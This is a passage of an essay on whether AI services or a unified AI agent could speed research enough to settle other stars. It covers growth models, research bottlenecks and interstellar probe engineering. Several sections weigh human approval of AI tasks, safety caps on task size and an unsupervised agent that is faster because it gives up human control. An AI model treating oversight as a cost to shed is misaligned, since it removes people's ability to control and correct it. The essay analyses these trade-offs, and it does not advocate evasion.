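The two studies also measure different things. Suppose 1,000 researchers produce 500 patents every year. When the total stock is 5,000 patents, it grows by 10% a year, and when it reaches 50,000, it grows by 1%. Patents per researcher haven't changed, but research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, has fallen tenfold. Both studies could therefore be right about their own measure. Fort and colleagues accept that more patents a year need not mean a faster-growing stock. But they add that the growth rate of the US patent stock rose over the period, with large swings, so this difference doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

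Fort and colleagues locate the problem in the second stage. Companies that patented more still grew faster, and this link strengthened over time. A patent stock growing 10 percentage points faster went with sales per worker growing 1.2 points faster at the start of the period and 3.7 points faster at the end. But the part of companies' growth that their own patents didn't explain declined from the early 1990s. Fort and colleagues suspect that ideas now spread less from one company to another, perhaps because large firms have become better at keeping rivals from using them.

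The *Asterisk* essay blames markets more directly. It cites research showing that less productive American firms have gained market share from more productive ones, and that lagging firms have become less likely to catch up with the leaders. It says nobody has a clear explanation for this.

These two diagnoses have different implications for AI. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank that employs one of Fort's co-authors, points out in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the economy needs more and better researchers, which AI could supply. If Fort and colleagues are right, extra researchers would produce many inventions that the economy fails to use. That would be a serious problem for living standards but a smaller one for settling other stars. A civilization that wanted a starship could pay for it directly, as the US government paid for the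 Moon landings, without waiting for a better engine to gain market share.

### What the statistics miss

Patent counts leave out inventions that companies keep secret or don't think are worth the legal cost. Nobody can patent a mathematical theorem, so the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds nothing to the count. Changes in patent law or in companies' legal strategies can also raise the count without any change in the number of inventions. A simple count also gives a minor adjustment to a running shoe the same weight as the transistor.

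Fort and colleagues try to account for patent quality. They count citations to each patent from other companies' patents, and they identify "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Citations per research dollar rose for most of the period and then leveled off. Breakthroughs per dollar surged with personal computers and the internet, fell steeply, and ended somewhat above where they started. This is roughly what we would expect if new fields open in bursts and then mature.

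Neither correction is perfect. As the patent office grants more patents, more documents can cite earlier ones, so citation counts can rise even if quality doesn't. The breakthrough measure subtracts each year's average novelty before ranking patents, so it could miss a decline that affected all patents equally. The stronger link between patents and company growth is some evidence against such a decline, but a company can also grow by taking customers from a rival, which adds nothing to a civilization's technology.

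Total factor productivity has worse problems as a measure of discovery. Guzey and colleagues point out that it fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982. During those years the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16%, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Productivity fell despite these advances because the economy was in poor shape, and the measure reflects recessions, management, energy use and misplaced investment as well as new technology. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although income per person had doubled.

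Measured productivity also leaves out benefits that people don't pay for. When Wikipedia replaced printed encyclopedias, readers got far more information, but encyclopedia sales disappeared from the economic statistics and almost nothing took their place. An invention also raises productivity only after people start using it. A working design for a fusion engine would have no effect on the figures until somebody built the engine and found a paying use for it.

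These faults make the 41-fold figure a poor estimate of how much harder discovery has become. They weaken the results for chips and crops less, because progress there is measured in physical quantities such as transistor counts and corn yields.

### What the evidence establishes

Steady exponential growth has needed rising research effort. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone believes that no more researchers were working on Moore's law in 2005 than in 1975. Even Guzey and colleagues call a constant number implausible. Fort and colleagues dispute the cause, but in their data research spending has roughly tripled since the late 1970s while growth in sales per worker has stayed fairly flat.

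Discovery can continue even as research productivity falls. Each further percentage of improvement takes more research effort, but in the formula above, even constant effort would keep technology improving, though ever more slowly. Research productivity in chips fell about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold.

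## Would research by AI services stop advancing or only slow down?

A civilization whose research keeps getting harder can still reach a distant technology if progress only slows down, but it may never get there if progress stops. Growth economists have a standard model that helps to tell these cases apart. It adds one term to the formula from Bloom and colleagues:

growth rate of *A* = α*S*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>−β</sup>.

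As before, *A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly discovery gets harder. The new term, λ, measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers, because they increasingly duplicate one another's work.

### If effort stays constant

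Suppose the amount of research effort never changes. Then *A*<sup>β</sup> rises by the same amount every year, which gives

*A*(*t*)/*A*(0) = (1 + β*gt*)<sup>1/β</sup>,

where *g* is today's growth rate and *t* is the number of years from now. With β at 3 and growth starting at 1% a year, technology would be about 3 times its present level after a thousand years, 31 times after a million, and 311 times after a billion. The first doubling takes 233 years, and each later one takes eight times as long as the one before.

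These are small gains for such long periods. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). At that pace, a 31-fold gain takes about 175 years, but it would take a million years with constant research effort.

Still, the formula has no ceiling, so it gives a date for reaching any level of technology. That date may be too distant to matter. A thousand-fold improvement, for example, would take 33 billion years, more than twice the present age of the universe. Economists fitted the model to less than a century of data, so the longer figures show how the formula behaves and aren't forecasts.

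### Machine researchers

Assuming constant research effort is reasonable if only people do research and the population levels off. But AI services that do research add to that effort, and their number depends on factories and power plants.

Multiplying research effort by *M* divides the time needed to reach any given level of technology by *M*<sup>λ</sup>. If λ is 1, a million times today's effort produces in a thousand years the 311-fold improvement that would take a billion years at today's effort. If λ is 0.5, the same increase in effort makes research only a thousand times as fast, so the 311-fold improvement takes a million years, and the first thousand years bring a 31-fold improvement.

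In the faster case, if the first doubling takes 233 years at today's effort, a million times the effort would complete it in about two hours. Nobody could build and test anything in that time, let alone use it to redesign an economy, so λ can't stay at 1 over such a large increase, at least not at the start. With λ at 0.5, the first doubling would still take only 85 days.

A million-fold increase in research effort is 20 doublings. US research effort grew by about 4.3% a year between the 1930s and the 2000s on Bloom and colleagues' measure, and at that rate 20 doublings would take a little over 300 years. Machines that build more machines could achieve that increase sooner. Technology doesn't have to slow down as long as effort keeps growing steadily. With the new term included, technology's long-run growth rate is λ/β times that of effort. Eventually the machines would use up the available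 energy and materials, and effort would level off. Research would then follow the slow path above, but from far more advanced technology and with far more effort.

### How good are the numbers?

Estimates of β vary widely between technologies. Bloom and colleagues give just over 3 for the whole US economy, 0.2 for chips, about 1 to 2 for listed companies, 3.7 to 6.8 for wheat, and 4.5 to 7.2 for corn.

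Suppose growth starts at 1% a year and research effort stays constant. Technology would improve 243-fold in a thousand years if all of it behaved like chips, but less than 5-fold in a million years if it behaved like corn on the worse measure. A starship needs many kinds of technology, and nobody knows which of these examples its engines or repair systems would resemble.

Estimates of λ are weaker, and economists can't choose λ independently of β. Past data mainly show how fast effort had to grow to keep technology growing, which lets economists estimate the ratio of λ to β. If much of the added effort was duplication, useful effort grew less than it seemed to, so discovery became harder by less than it seemed to. Charles Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) therefore pairs a λ of 1 with a β of about 3, and a λ of ¾ with a β of about 2. By the same reasoning, a λ of ½ goes with a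 β of about 1.5.

The table shows how many times better than today's technology would be, again starting from growth of 1% a year.

| λ | β | Today's effort, 1,000 years | Today's effort, 1 million years | A million times the effort, 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.1 | 31 | 311 |
| ¾ | 2 | 4.6 | 141 | 795 |
| ½ | 1.5 | 6.3 | 608 | 608 |
| ½ | 3 | 3.1 | 31 | 31 |

The last row combines heavy duplication with steeply rising difficulty, and it fits the past badly. With those values, the actual growth in US research effort would have supported technological growth of about 0.7% a year, roughly half of what happened. In the rows that fit better, more duplication goes with a better long-run outlook. This slightly odd result depends on λ staying the same with a million times as many researchers as today, and duplication could easily get worse at that scale.

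### What would make technology level off?

In this model, technology has a ceiling only if the total useful effort that people and machines will ever put into research is finite. A steady decline in effort has this effect. If effort falls by 1% a year forever, all future research adds up to 100 years' worth at today's level. Technology can therefore never pass the level that constant effort would reach in a century, which is

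(1 + 3 × 0.01 × 100)<sup>1/3</sup> = 4<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 1.6

times the present one. For effort falling at any constant rate η, the ceiling is (1 + β*g*/λη)<sup>1/β</sup>.

Charles Jones derived this result to study what happens if the human population shrinks. He notes that women in rich countries already have fewer than two children on average, and that the recent figures are 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. If population fell by 1% a year, income per person would level off between 60% and 90% above its present level under his two pairs of values. He calls this outcome the "Empty Planet" because living standards stop rising while the population approaches zero. In the same model, if the population stays constant, income per person keeps growing without limit, though more and more slowly.

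With machine researchers, research would no longer depend on birth rates. But it could still decline if people chose to run fewer machines, perhaps because voters lost interest or a treaty restricted AI. If effort rose to a million times its present level and then declined by 1% a year, technology would level off at about 144 times today's. With a slower decline, it might not level off. For example, if annual effort halved each time the age of the research program doubled, total effort would still grow without limit.

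Market incentives alone might also reduce research effort. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) imagine that every innovation needs a quick step by machines and then a step by human researchers. If the machines speed up so much that a better product replaces each new one almost immediately, companies earn nothing from the human step and stop paying for it. Governments could still fund the research.

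A finite stock of discoveries would also produce a plateau. If researchers test designs whose quality is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of nine designs scores 0.9 on average and the best of 99 scores 0.99, but none can score above 1. Heat engines have a limit of this kind. An engine that takes in heat at 900 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can't turn more than two thirds of that heat into work, whatever its design.

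Services and a unified agent would face the same stock of discoveries. Aghion and colleagues write that AI might fix a problem with the fishermen, but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond". If research plateaued, it would do so at technological maturity if nothing useful was left to find, and below it if some possible technologies were too difficult to develop.

A line of research can also stop completely at an essential step that nobody can carry out, such as an experiment that needs too much energy.

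### Bottleneck tasks

More often, an essential step is only slow. Economists call such steps "weak links", and some name the theory about them after the rubber O-rings whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. That failure would have destroyed the shuttle even if every other part had been perfect.

Aghion and colleagues apply this to research by treating each discovery as the product of many tasks, none of which can fully replace another. Suppose machines take over a fixed share of the tasks and people do the rest. As machines become more plentiful, the pace of research comes to depend entirely on the number of people. Automation gives research a one-time boost, but effective research effort is capped, so extra machines soon add almost nothing.

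How high is the cap? Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates it for a research group with a fixed budget. He combines the tasks using the harmonic mean, an average that slow tasks dominate. If two tasks both start at speed 1 and one becomes infinitely fast, their harmonic mean rises only to 2. He also assumes that machines, materials and buildings account for a third of research spending. If machines became infinitely good at every task they do, research would speed up by a factor of

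1/(⅔*h*)<sup>2</sup>,

where *h* is the share of today's human research tasks that people still do. The square reflects two separate gains. If nine out of ten equal steps become instant, only a tenth of the slow work remains, and the group can also put ten times as many people on it.

| Share of today's human research tasks automated | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
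| 90% | 225 |
| 99% | 22,500 |
| 99.9% | 2.25 million |

By this formula, speeding up research a million-fold would require automating all but about one in 670 of the tasks that human researchers do now. Making AI better at the tasks it already does helps much less than extending it to new ones.

Some evidence supports the harmonic mean. Benjamin Jones cites an earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how strongly one contributor's weakness holds back a team in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The median field was close to the harmonic mean. That study compared people with other people, so it's indirect evidence about machines. Jones also points out that a computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet our understanding of economics, his own field, hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. Similarly,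 AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, solved one part of drug design without making the whole process much faster.

### Can the bottlenecks disappear?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, look at what happens when machines keep taking over new tasks. Here the Jones is Charles, and the model covers the production of both goods and ideas. It uses a λ of 1 and a β of 3. There are three main cases:

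- If people always have to do some of the tasks, growth first rises and then falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which the model puts at 0.5% a year.
- If machines eventually do everything, growth accelerates until output becomes infinite on a particular date. Real economies would run into physical limits long before then.
- If the human share shrinks toward zero but never gets there, growth may or may not explode, depending on how strongly new ideas speed up automation.

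In simulations based on the history of American business, annual growth rises only from 2% to about 2.5% by 2075, and the three cases look the same for roughly 75 years. When Jones and Tonetti assume instead that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless humans still do some tasks. People could therefore live through decades of an AI boom without being able to tell whether a slowdown was coming.

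Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates are shaky because they rely on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines had taken over in each industry and when. In the private business sector, the results suggest that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

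Other writers expect faster change. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Charles Jones does. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the disagreement is largely about how seriously to take bottlenecks. The eventual level of technology depends less on when automation comes than on whether some tasks will always require humans, and neither economic history nor recent AI progress can settle that.

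### Instruments, services and human decisions

A world that chooses to use AI only as an instrument permanently reserves some tasks for humans. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) describes AI in roughly this role, as a tool that helps scientists search through huge numbers of possible combinations while the scientists still supply judgment. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) similarly says that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

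As long as people keep those tasks, the number of researchers limits how fast research can go. If that number stays constant, technology keeps advancing slowly without limit, but if it shrinks by a steady percentage every year, technology levels off. A civilization that restricted itself to instruments and also had a falling population could permanently stop advancing, perhaps well short of the technology it needed to reach other stars.

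Continued automation could prevent this. Aghion and colleagues show that even a constant number of researchers can support steady growth if machines take over a fixed share of the remaining human tasks every year. With the harmonic mean, automating 2% of the remaining tasks each year makes effective effort grow by 4% a year. With β at 3, technology then grows by 1.3% a year, or by 1% if the number of researchers is falling by 1% a year. But people would do less and less of the research, so a world of instruments would gradually become a world of comprehensive services.

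Comprehensive services would do all the research tasks, so the number of scientists would no longer limit research, but equipment and experiments would. Suppose services do every human research task infinitely well, but intelligence can't speed up half of the other inputs, such as accelerators, materials and buildings. Those inputs account for a sixth of today's research costs, so Benjamin Jones's formula gives a maximum speed-up of 1/(⅙)<sup>2</sup>, or 36. In the growth model, research that was 36 times as fast would improve technology about 10-fold in a thousand years, compared with 3-fold at today's pace. To make research a million times as fast, the civilization would also need a research budget about 28,000 times as large, most of it for laboratories.

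This calculation holds the slow equipment fixed, but better technology should improve it. The calculation is probably too pessimistic for chemistry, where services could run many small experiments at the same time, but it may be about right for testing whether a component survives 50 years of radiation.

People would still choose the projects in a world of services, and their decisions could become a bottleneck. The total amount of research can't exceed the number of decisions people make multiplied by the average amount of work each one authorizes. If a million supervisors each approved ten tasks a day, 250 days a year, they would approve 2.5 billion tasks a year. Under a safety rule that limited each task to one month's work by a human researcher, those approvals would authorize up to about 200 million years of human research every year. With a limit of ten years' work per task, the total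 would be up to 25 billion years.

A cap on the size of services might seem attractive because large services come close to being agents, but it would therefore also cap research. This would normally only slow progress. But if the number of supervisors kept falling while the size limit stayed the same, research effort would shrink too, and technology would level off as it does when human scientists disappear. Avoiding that would require a stable number of supervisors or larger tasks.

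### The stagnation argument

Some longtermists, who judge choices mainly by their effects on the very distant future, argue that humanity would stagnate permanently without advanced AI. They picture people living on Earth for another 100,000 years in roughly today's conditions, until a supervolcano or an asteroid kills them. They consider this almost as great a loss as early extinction, because humanity would never reach the stars.

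The future that these longtermists describe lacks any AI system that can make plans and understand its own strategic situation, along with anything more capable. That threshold is far below a unified superintelligent agent. A service that coordinates a 30-year engineering program has to make plans, and would probably need some understanding of its place in the program. Much of what Drexler proposes may therefore be absent from that future. The longtermists mainly warn about relying on instruments alone, or on even less.

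The claim that instruments would stagnate is too strong unless research effort declines. In the growth model with β at 3, constant effort for 100,000 years improves technology about 14-fold. That is slow progress, but conditions at the end would be very different from today's. If effort instead fell by 1% a year, technology would stop improving at 1.6 times its present level, and "stagnation" would be a fair description.

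Part of the case for advanced AI is that it could quickly finish scientific projects that might otherwise take thousands of years. This is a good reason to expect long delays without it, which are dangerous if something might destroy civilization in the meantime. But people could still finish these projects eventually, even if they took thousands of years.

### Would a unified agent avoid these limits?

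A unified agent would do research faster than services because it would not have to wait for people to approve its projects. But that speed would come from giving up the control that services are supposed to preserve. The agent's advantage would shrink if people trusted services with larger tasks.

An agent might also waste less effort, because it could keep track of every experiment, while separate services might repeat one another's failures. If λ were 1 for the agent and 0.5 for the services, and both had a β of 3 and a million times today's effort, the agent would reach any given technology in a thousandth of the time. But the real difference could be much smaller, because services can share a database of failed experiments, and an agent large enough to use all that hardware would have to coordinate its own parts.

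Self-improvement doesn't clearly help the agent either. Aghion and colleagues model an AI system that works on its own intelligence. They find that its progress accelerates without limit only if each gain speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Otherwise its progress slows, as in any other field. The same condition applies to services that develop better services.

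A unified agent would face the same physical limits as AI services. It would have to wait just as long for a 50-year radiation test, though either might design a better test. Aghion and colleagues consider a superintelligence that becomes infinitely productive at some tasks but can't radically improve the others. Growth then depends on the tasks that are "essential but hard to improve", and may nearly stop.

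Rising difficulty also narrows the technology gap between fast and slow researchers. If an agent were 100 times as productive as a set of services and β were 3, its technology would eventually be about 4.6 times as advanced as theirs, since 100<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 4.6. The services would take 100 times as long to reach the same level, or 10,000 years to do what the agent does in a century.

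## What would it take to settle other stars?

Slow research matters less if a civilization needs only modest technology to settle other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that it needs surprisingly little. They calculated that about six hours of the Sun's energy output could launch probes toward every reachable galaxy.

They were writing about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. If humans could manage this launch, older civilizations in other galaxies could have done so too, which makes the lack of any sign of them harder to explain. They used exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows future engineers to build, without predicting when they will build it.

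### From Mercury to other galaxies

The cargo in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan is a replicator, the part of a von Neumann probe that does the building and copying. They give it a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They point out that the smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and that an acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns. Their upper limit of 500 tons comes from a starship that Freitas (1980) designed in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, assuming that space and manufacturing technology would improve only about tenfold.

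The energy comes from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, made with metal from Mercury. Automated machines begin with one square kilometer of solar panels on its surface. They use a tenth of the power to throw rock into space, where factories spend five years turning half of it into collectors and moving them into orbit. The new collectors then beam power back to Mercury. On these figures, one square kilometer of collectors can lift enough rock in five years to make more than 600 square kilometers of new ones. Six rounds would surround the Sun. In the full calculation, the machines take Mercury apart in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

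The swarm powers launchers that stay behind, such as coilguns, which accelerate a projectile with magnets. A probe therefore needs fuel only for slowing down, but it needs a great deal. To lose a speed *v*, it has to start with a mass *m*<sub>0</sub> that satisfies

*v*/*c* = tanh[(*u*/*c*) ln(*m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>)],

where *c* is the speed of light, *u* is the speed of the rocket's exhaust, and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the mass that arrives. A fission rocket's exhaust would leave at about 4% of the speed of light. A probe arriving at half the speed of light would then need about a million tons of launch mass for every ton of replicator.

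| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass, 30-gram replicator | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

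Slower probes reach fewer galaxies because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away. The times assume that the swarm captures a third of the Sun's output, that the launchers waste half of that, and that civilization uses no energy for anything else. They also include spares, with two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, where dust is more dangerous.

The probes fly straight to their targets instead of hopping from star to star. On arrival, each replicator builds a swarm of its own and sends probes to the other stars in its galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that two or three generations of replicators could reach nearly every star.

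### A crude replicator would be enough

The heavy replicator weighs nearly 17 million times as much as the light one. In the worst case, this lengthens the launch from six hours to 11,400 years. But a flight to the nearest large galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, takes three million years at 80% of the speed of light. Progressing from the heavy design to the light one would therefore bring the arrival forward by less than 0.5%. A civilization could begin to expand with technology far below the limits of physics.

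The fission column for the heavy replicator is too optimistic, though. Each probe would weigh about 580 million tons, nearly all of it uranium. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that Mercury contains about three trillion tons of uranium, enough for roughly 5,000 such probes, but the plan requires 231 million. Even 5,000 is too high, because their rocket burns uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium.

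Settling our own galaxy is much easier because the probes can fly more slowly. At 10% of the speed of light, the same equation gives a launch mass of about 6,300 tons for a 500-ton replicator with a fission rocket. With a launcher that wastes half its energy, each launch would take about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> joules. In a 2014 review of the feasibility of interstellar settlement, the philosopher Nick Beckstead put the world's energy production in 2007 at roughly 10<sup>18</sup> joules a day, so one launch would use between 10 and 20 years of the world's energy. That is far beyond any present budget, but collectors that caught little more than a trillionth of the Sun's light could power one launch a year, and building them would not require dismantling Mercury.

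*Can catch up growth take us to stars* (2012) examines how much humanity could do if it deployed existing technology widely. It responds to people who accept that settling the galaxy is physically possible but think it won't happen even in a million years.

### What the plan takes for granted

Armstrong and Sandberg rely on the assumptions that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature and that they can automate any task anyone can perform. In his talk *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong allows a few thousand years for all this, which he says "rounds to zero on a cosmic scale."

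Self-copying machines and intelligence are possible, since bacteria and people exist. But an acorn grows with soil, air and water, and a replicator on an asteroid would have none of these. No organism refines uranium or builds a laser. Some algae double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances. There are therefore natural examples of several abilities that a replicator needs, but not of one machine with all of them. This makes the 30-gram replicator much more speculative than the 500-ton one, which uses ordinary mines, refineries and factories. Human industry as a whole already copies its own machines, with people doing part of the work.

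The Mercury plan depends heavily on the assumption that automation removes the need for those people. If the power supply grows 600-fold in five years, the mining robots, launchers and factories have to multiply at about the same rate, which is too fast for any human workforce to keep up.

Drexler's argument for services starts from nearly the same premise, so the agreement isn't independent support for him. Armstrong and Sandberg take their definition of exploratory engineering from one of his books, illustrate it with his diagram, and thank him for his help. They give no new reason to believe that AI can automate everything, but they show that if it can, a shortage of energy or raw materials is unlikely to stop a civilization from settling other stars.

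### What nobody can build yet

Several parts of the plan are well beyond present engineering:

- **A launcher.** A coilgun that accelerated a probe at 1,000 times Earth's gravity would have to be about 1.4 billion kilometers long to reach half the speed of light. That is the distance from the Sun to Saturn. A laser or particle beam could push the probe without a barrel, but nobody has built one on this scale.
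- **A rocket to slow down.** No fission rocket has exhaust anywhere near 4% of the speed of light, no fusion rocket exists, and physicists have made antimatter only in minute quantities.
- **Machinery that lasts.** The probe has to start working after centuries in space, or after millions of years if it is going to another galaxy.
- **An unattended industry in space.** This would have to find ore, refine it, make parts, and repair its own equipment.
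- **A closed replicator.** This is a machine that can make every one of its own parts.

Closure is the hardest of these, and engineers have studied it for decades. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* credits Freitas with the first quantitative engineering analysis of a complete self-replicating starship, with special attention to closure. In the same year, a summer study produced NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), which describes a self-replicating factory on the Moon. But according to Borgue and Hein's *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), the self-copying robots that engineers have made only assemble copies from prefabricated parts.

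Borgue and Hein designed a probe that would weigh under 100 kilograms and use existing or near-term technology. They estimate that it could copy 70% of its own mass, mainly by 3D printing. The microchips would come from Earth, because machines that can print electronics are heavy, complicated and difficult to copy.

A replicator that can make only 70% of its own mass can't keep growing exponentially. Thirty tons of parts from home would be enough for 100 tons of copies, and then it would have to stop. If it could make 99% of its own mass, the same 30 tons would be enough for 3,000 tons of copies. That might be plenty for exploring the asteroids, where a supply ship takes months or years, but at another star the next delivery could be decades away.

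Freitas had trouble with chips too. He calculated that making his factory's electronics on schedule would take more than 700 tons of specialized robots, but the whole seed the starship lands weighs only 443 tons. So he planned for some robots to spend 267 years making more robots before they switched to electronics.

In 2020, Borgue and Hein thought the main limitation was AI, which couldn't yet manage a mine and a factory or even land a spacecraft reliably. AI has improved a lot since then, but nobody has built a chip factory that a probe could carry. Getting a probe to make all its own parts now looks more like a manufacturing problem than a software one, though AI services might help solve it.

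### Dust, wear and slowing down

Beckstead found no book or scientific paper arguing that interstellar settlement is impossible in principle. He decided that this couldn't be only because enthusiasts write most of the papers. Most NASA researchers seemed to have no opinion, and the skeptical journalists he read often ignored obvious replies. For example, some argued that weightlessness would ruin the travelers' health without mentioning that a rotating spaceship can simulate gravity.

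Dust is a more serious problem. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive a blow as powerful as a grenade, and that it packs itself into a cross-section of one square centimeter during the flight. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is then

*R* = e<sup>*dA*ρ</sup>,

where *d* is the distance, *A* is the cross-section, and ρ is the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies, *R* is about 31, which they round up to 40. Because the formula is exponential, ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion. They say that even leaving our local group of galaxies would then be difficult, though by their own formula a galaxy 300 million light-years away would still take only two or three probes.

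Space inside a galaxy contains far more dust, but a probe heading for a nearby star can fly more slowly. Beckstead calculated that hitting a one-milligram grain at 10% of the speed of light would release about as much energy as 100 kilograms of TNT, and at 1%, about one kilogram. A skeptic he cites had compared hitting something the size of a grain of salt to meeting a hydrogen bomb, which would release far more energy. The most thorough study Beckstead found recommended preparing for grains of 0.01 milligrams. A shield could plausibly withstand these, though it would add weight.

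Wear is harder to assess. Geoffrey Landis, a NASA scientist, told Beckstead that few machines can work for hundreds or thousands of years, and that it wasn't clear whether repair systems would solve the problem. The best precedent was the spacecraft Voyager 1, which had by then worked for over 36 years without a critical failure. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that if a probe can stay inert on the way to another star, it can probably stay inert on the way to another galaxy. This is one of their weaker steps, because at half the speed of light the trip takes about eight years to the nearest star and five million to the nearest large galaxy, and a probe that survived the radiation on the first trip could easily fail on the second.

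Slowing down is the other weak point. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a fission rocket extracts 90% of the available energy from its fuel, and say that current reactor designs could exceed 50%. At 50%, the probe with a 30-gram replicator would have to weigh about 3,500 tons instead of 31. Their fusion rocket burns tritium, which has a half-life of about 12 years, so almost none would be left after a long flight. The probe would have to make tritium on arrival or use a different reaction. However, they ignore magnetic sails, which could slow a probe by pushing against the magnetic field of its destination. *Self replicating probes in SETI* (2022) lists magnetic and electric sails as propulsion options. Efficiency also matters less at lower speeds. At 10% of the speed of light, reducing it from 90% to 50% raises the ratio of launch mass to replicator mass only from about 13 to 30.

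The science fiction writer Charles Stross raised a different doubt in his interview with Beckstead. He thought our industrial civilization probably needs at least a billion people, and he found it very hard to see how a colony of fewer than hundreds of thousands could reproduce it. But he expected humanity to settle the stars if it develops advanced AI and robots, so his objection is another reason the automation premise matters.

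The Fermi paradox provides some evidence against all these plans. By Armstrong and Sandberg's count, civilizations in more than 2.5 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. Perhaps none did because some essential technology is impossible. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that the obstacle would have to stop every species, whatever methods the species tried. Intelligent life could also be very rare, in which case the absence of visitors is only weak evidence that the technology is impossible.

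### How much research is left?

Showing that physics allows a replicator doesn't tell us how long researchers would take to develop one. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but rarely about how difficult particular technologies are to develop.

Economic forecasts are a poor guide to when people could settle other stars. AI could raise the world's output a hundredfold without people reaching the stars, because the extra output could consist of better housing, medicine and entertainment. Epoch AI adds that measured GDP growth could fall during what anyone would call an economic explosion. Growth models can estimate when technology will be 31 times as good as today's, but not whether a starship needs technology that is five times as good or 5,000 times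 as good.

Epoch AI proposes that researchers pick a technology, such as a self-replicating interstellar probe, and define it precisely. They would then state their assumptions about the number, speed and skill of the AI workers and the equipment they control, estimate how long those workers would take, and vary the assumptions to see what changes.

Exploratory engineering has succeeded before. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Arthur C. Clarke proposed communications satellites about 19 years ahead of time. Epoch AI admits that it chose these successes and that a list of failures might look much worse. Both men also showed that something was possible without addressing the harder question of how much work it would take.

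Epoch AI argues that even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, we can ask what a billion AI systems could do if each only matched the best human experts. If they could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter systems could too. This approach suits a world of AI services well, because the estimate doesn't depend on whether the systems are parts of a single agent.

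The only public study of this kind that Epoch AI could think of is by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year without further breakthroughs. *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, from his longer series, is about how fast energy production could grow if robots provided the labor and engineers designed everything for rapid copying.

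An economy that runs on solar panels can grow only as fast as the panels produce the energy needed to make more of them. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces ten a day, it needs ten days to produce enough energy for another. Today's panels take about a year, partly because manufacturers build them to last 25 years. Binder designs a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimeter thick that robots would roll out and staple to the ground. It has to last only one year. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometer power line, the system would produce the energy needed to make it in about ten days. After he adds the factories and the delays in building them, energy production could double in about 16 days. His other designs give doubling times between ten days and a month.

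That is much faster than the Solar System's settlers would need. If each round of construction on Mercury took 50 years instead of five, surrounding the Sun would take about 300 years, which is still much shorter than the flights that follow.

The study covers only energy, however. Binder says chips, robots and vehicles could take longer to multiply and are harder to analyze from basic physics. His batteries take oxygen from the air, and his plastic needs a plentiful source of carbon, so the design wouldn't work on Mercury. Most importantly, the study shows how fast an industry could grow once robots can do all the work, but how much research it would take to reach that point, or to build a closed replicator, remains unknown. One reader who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but establishes "very little about its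 likelihood."

### Can a distant probe be a service?

The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, so a probe there would wait more than eight years for an answer from Earth. A probe in the nearest large galaxy would wait about five million years. Either probe would have to make its own decisions, which might seem to require the kind of unified superintelligent agent that people wanted to avoid.

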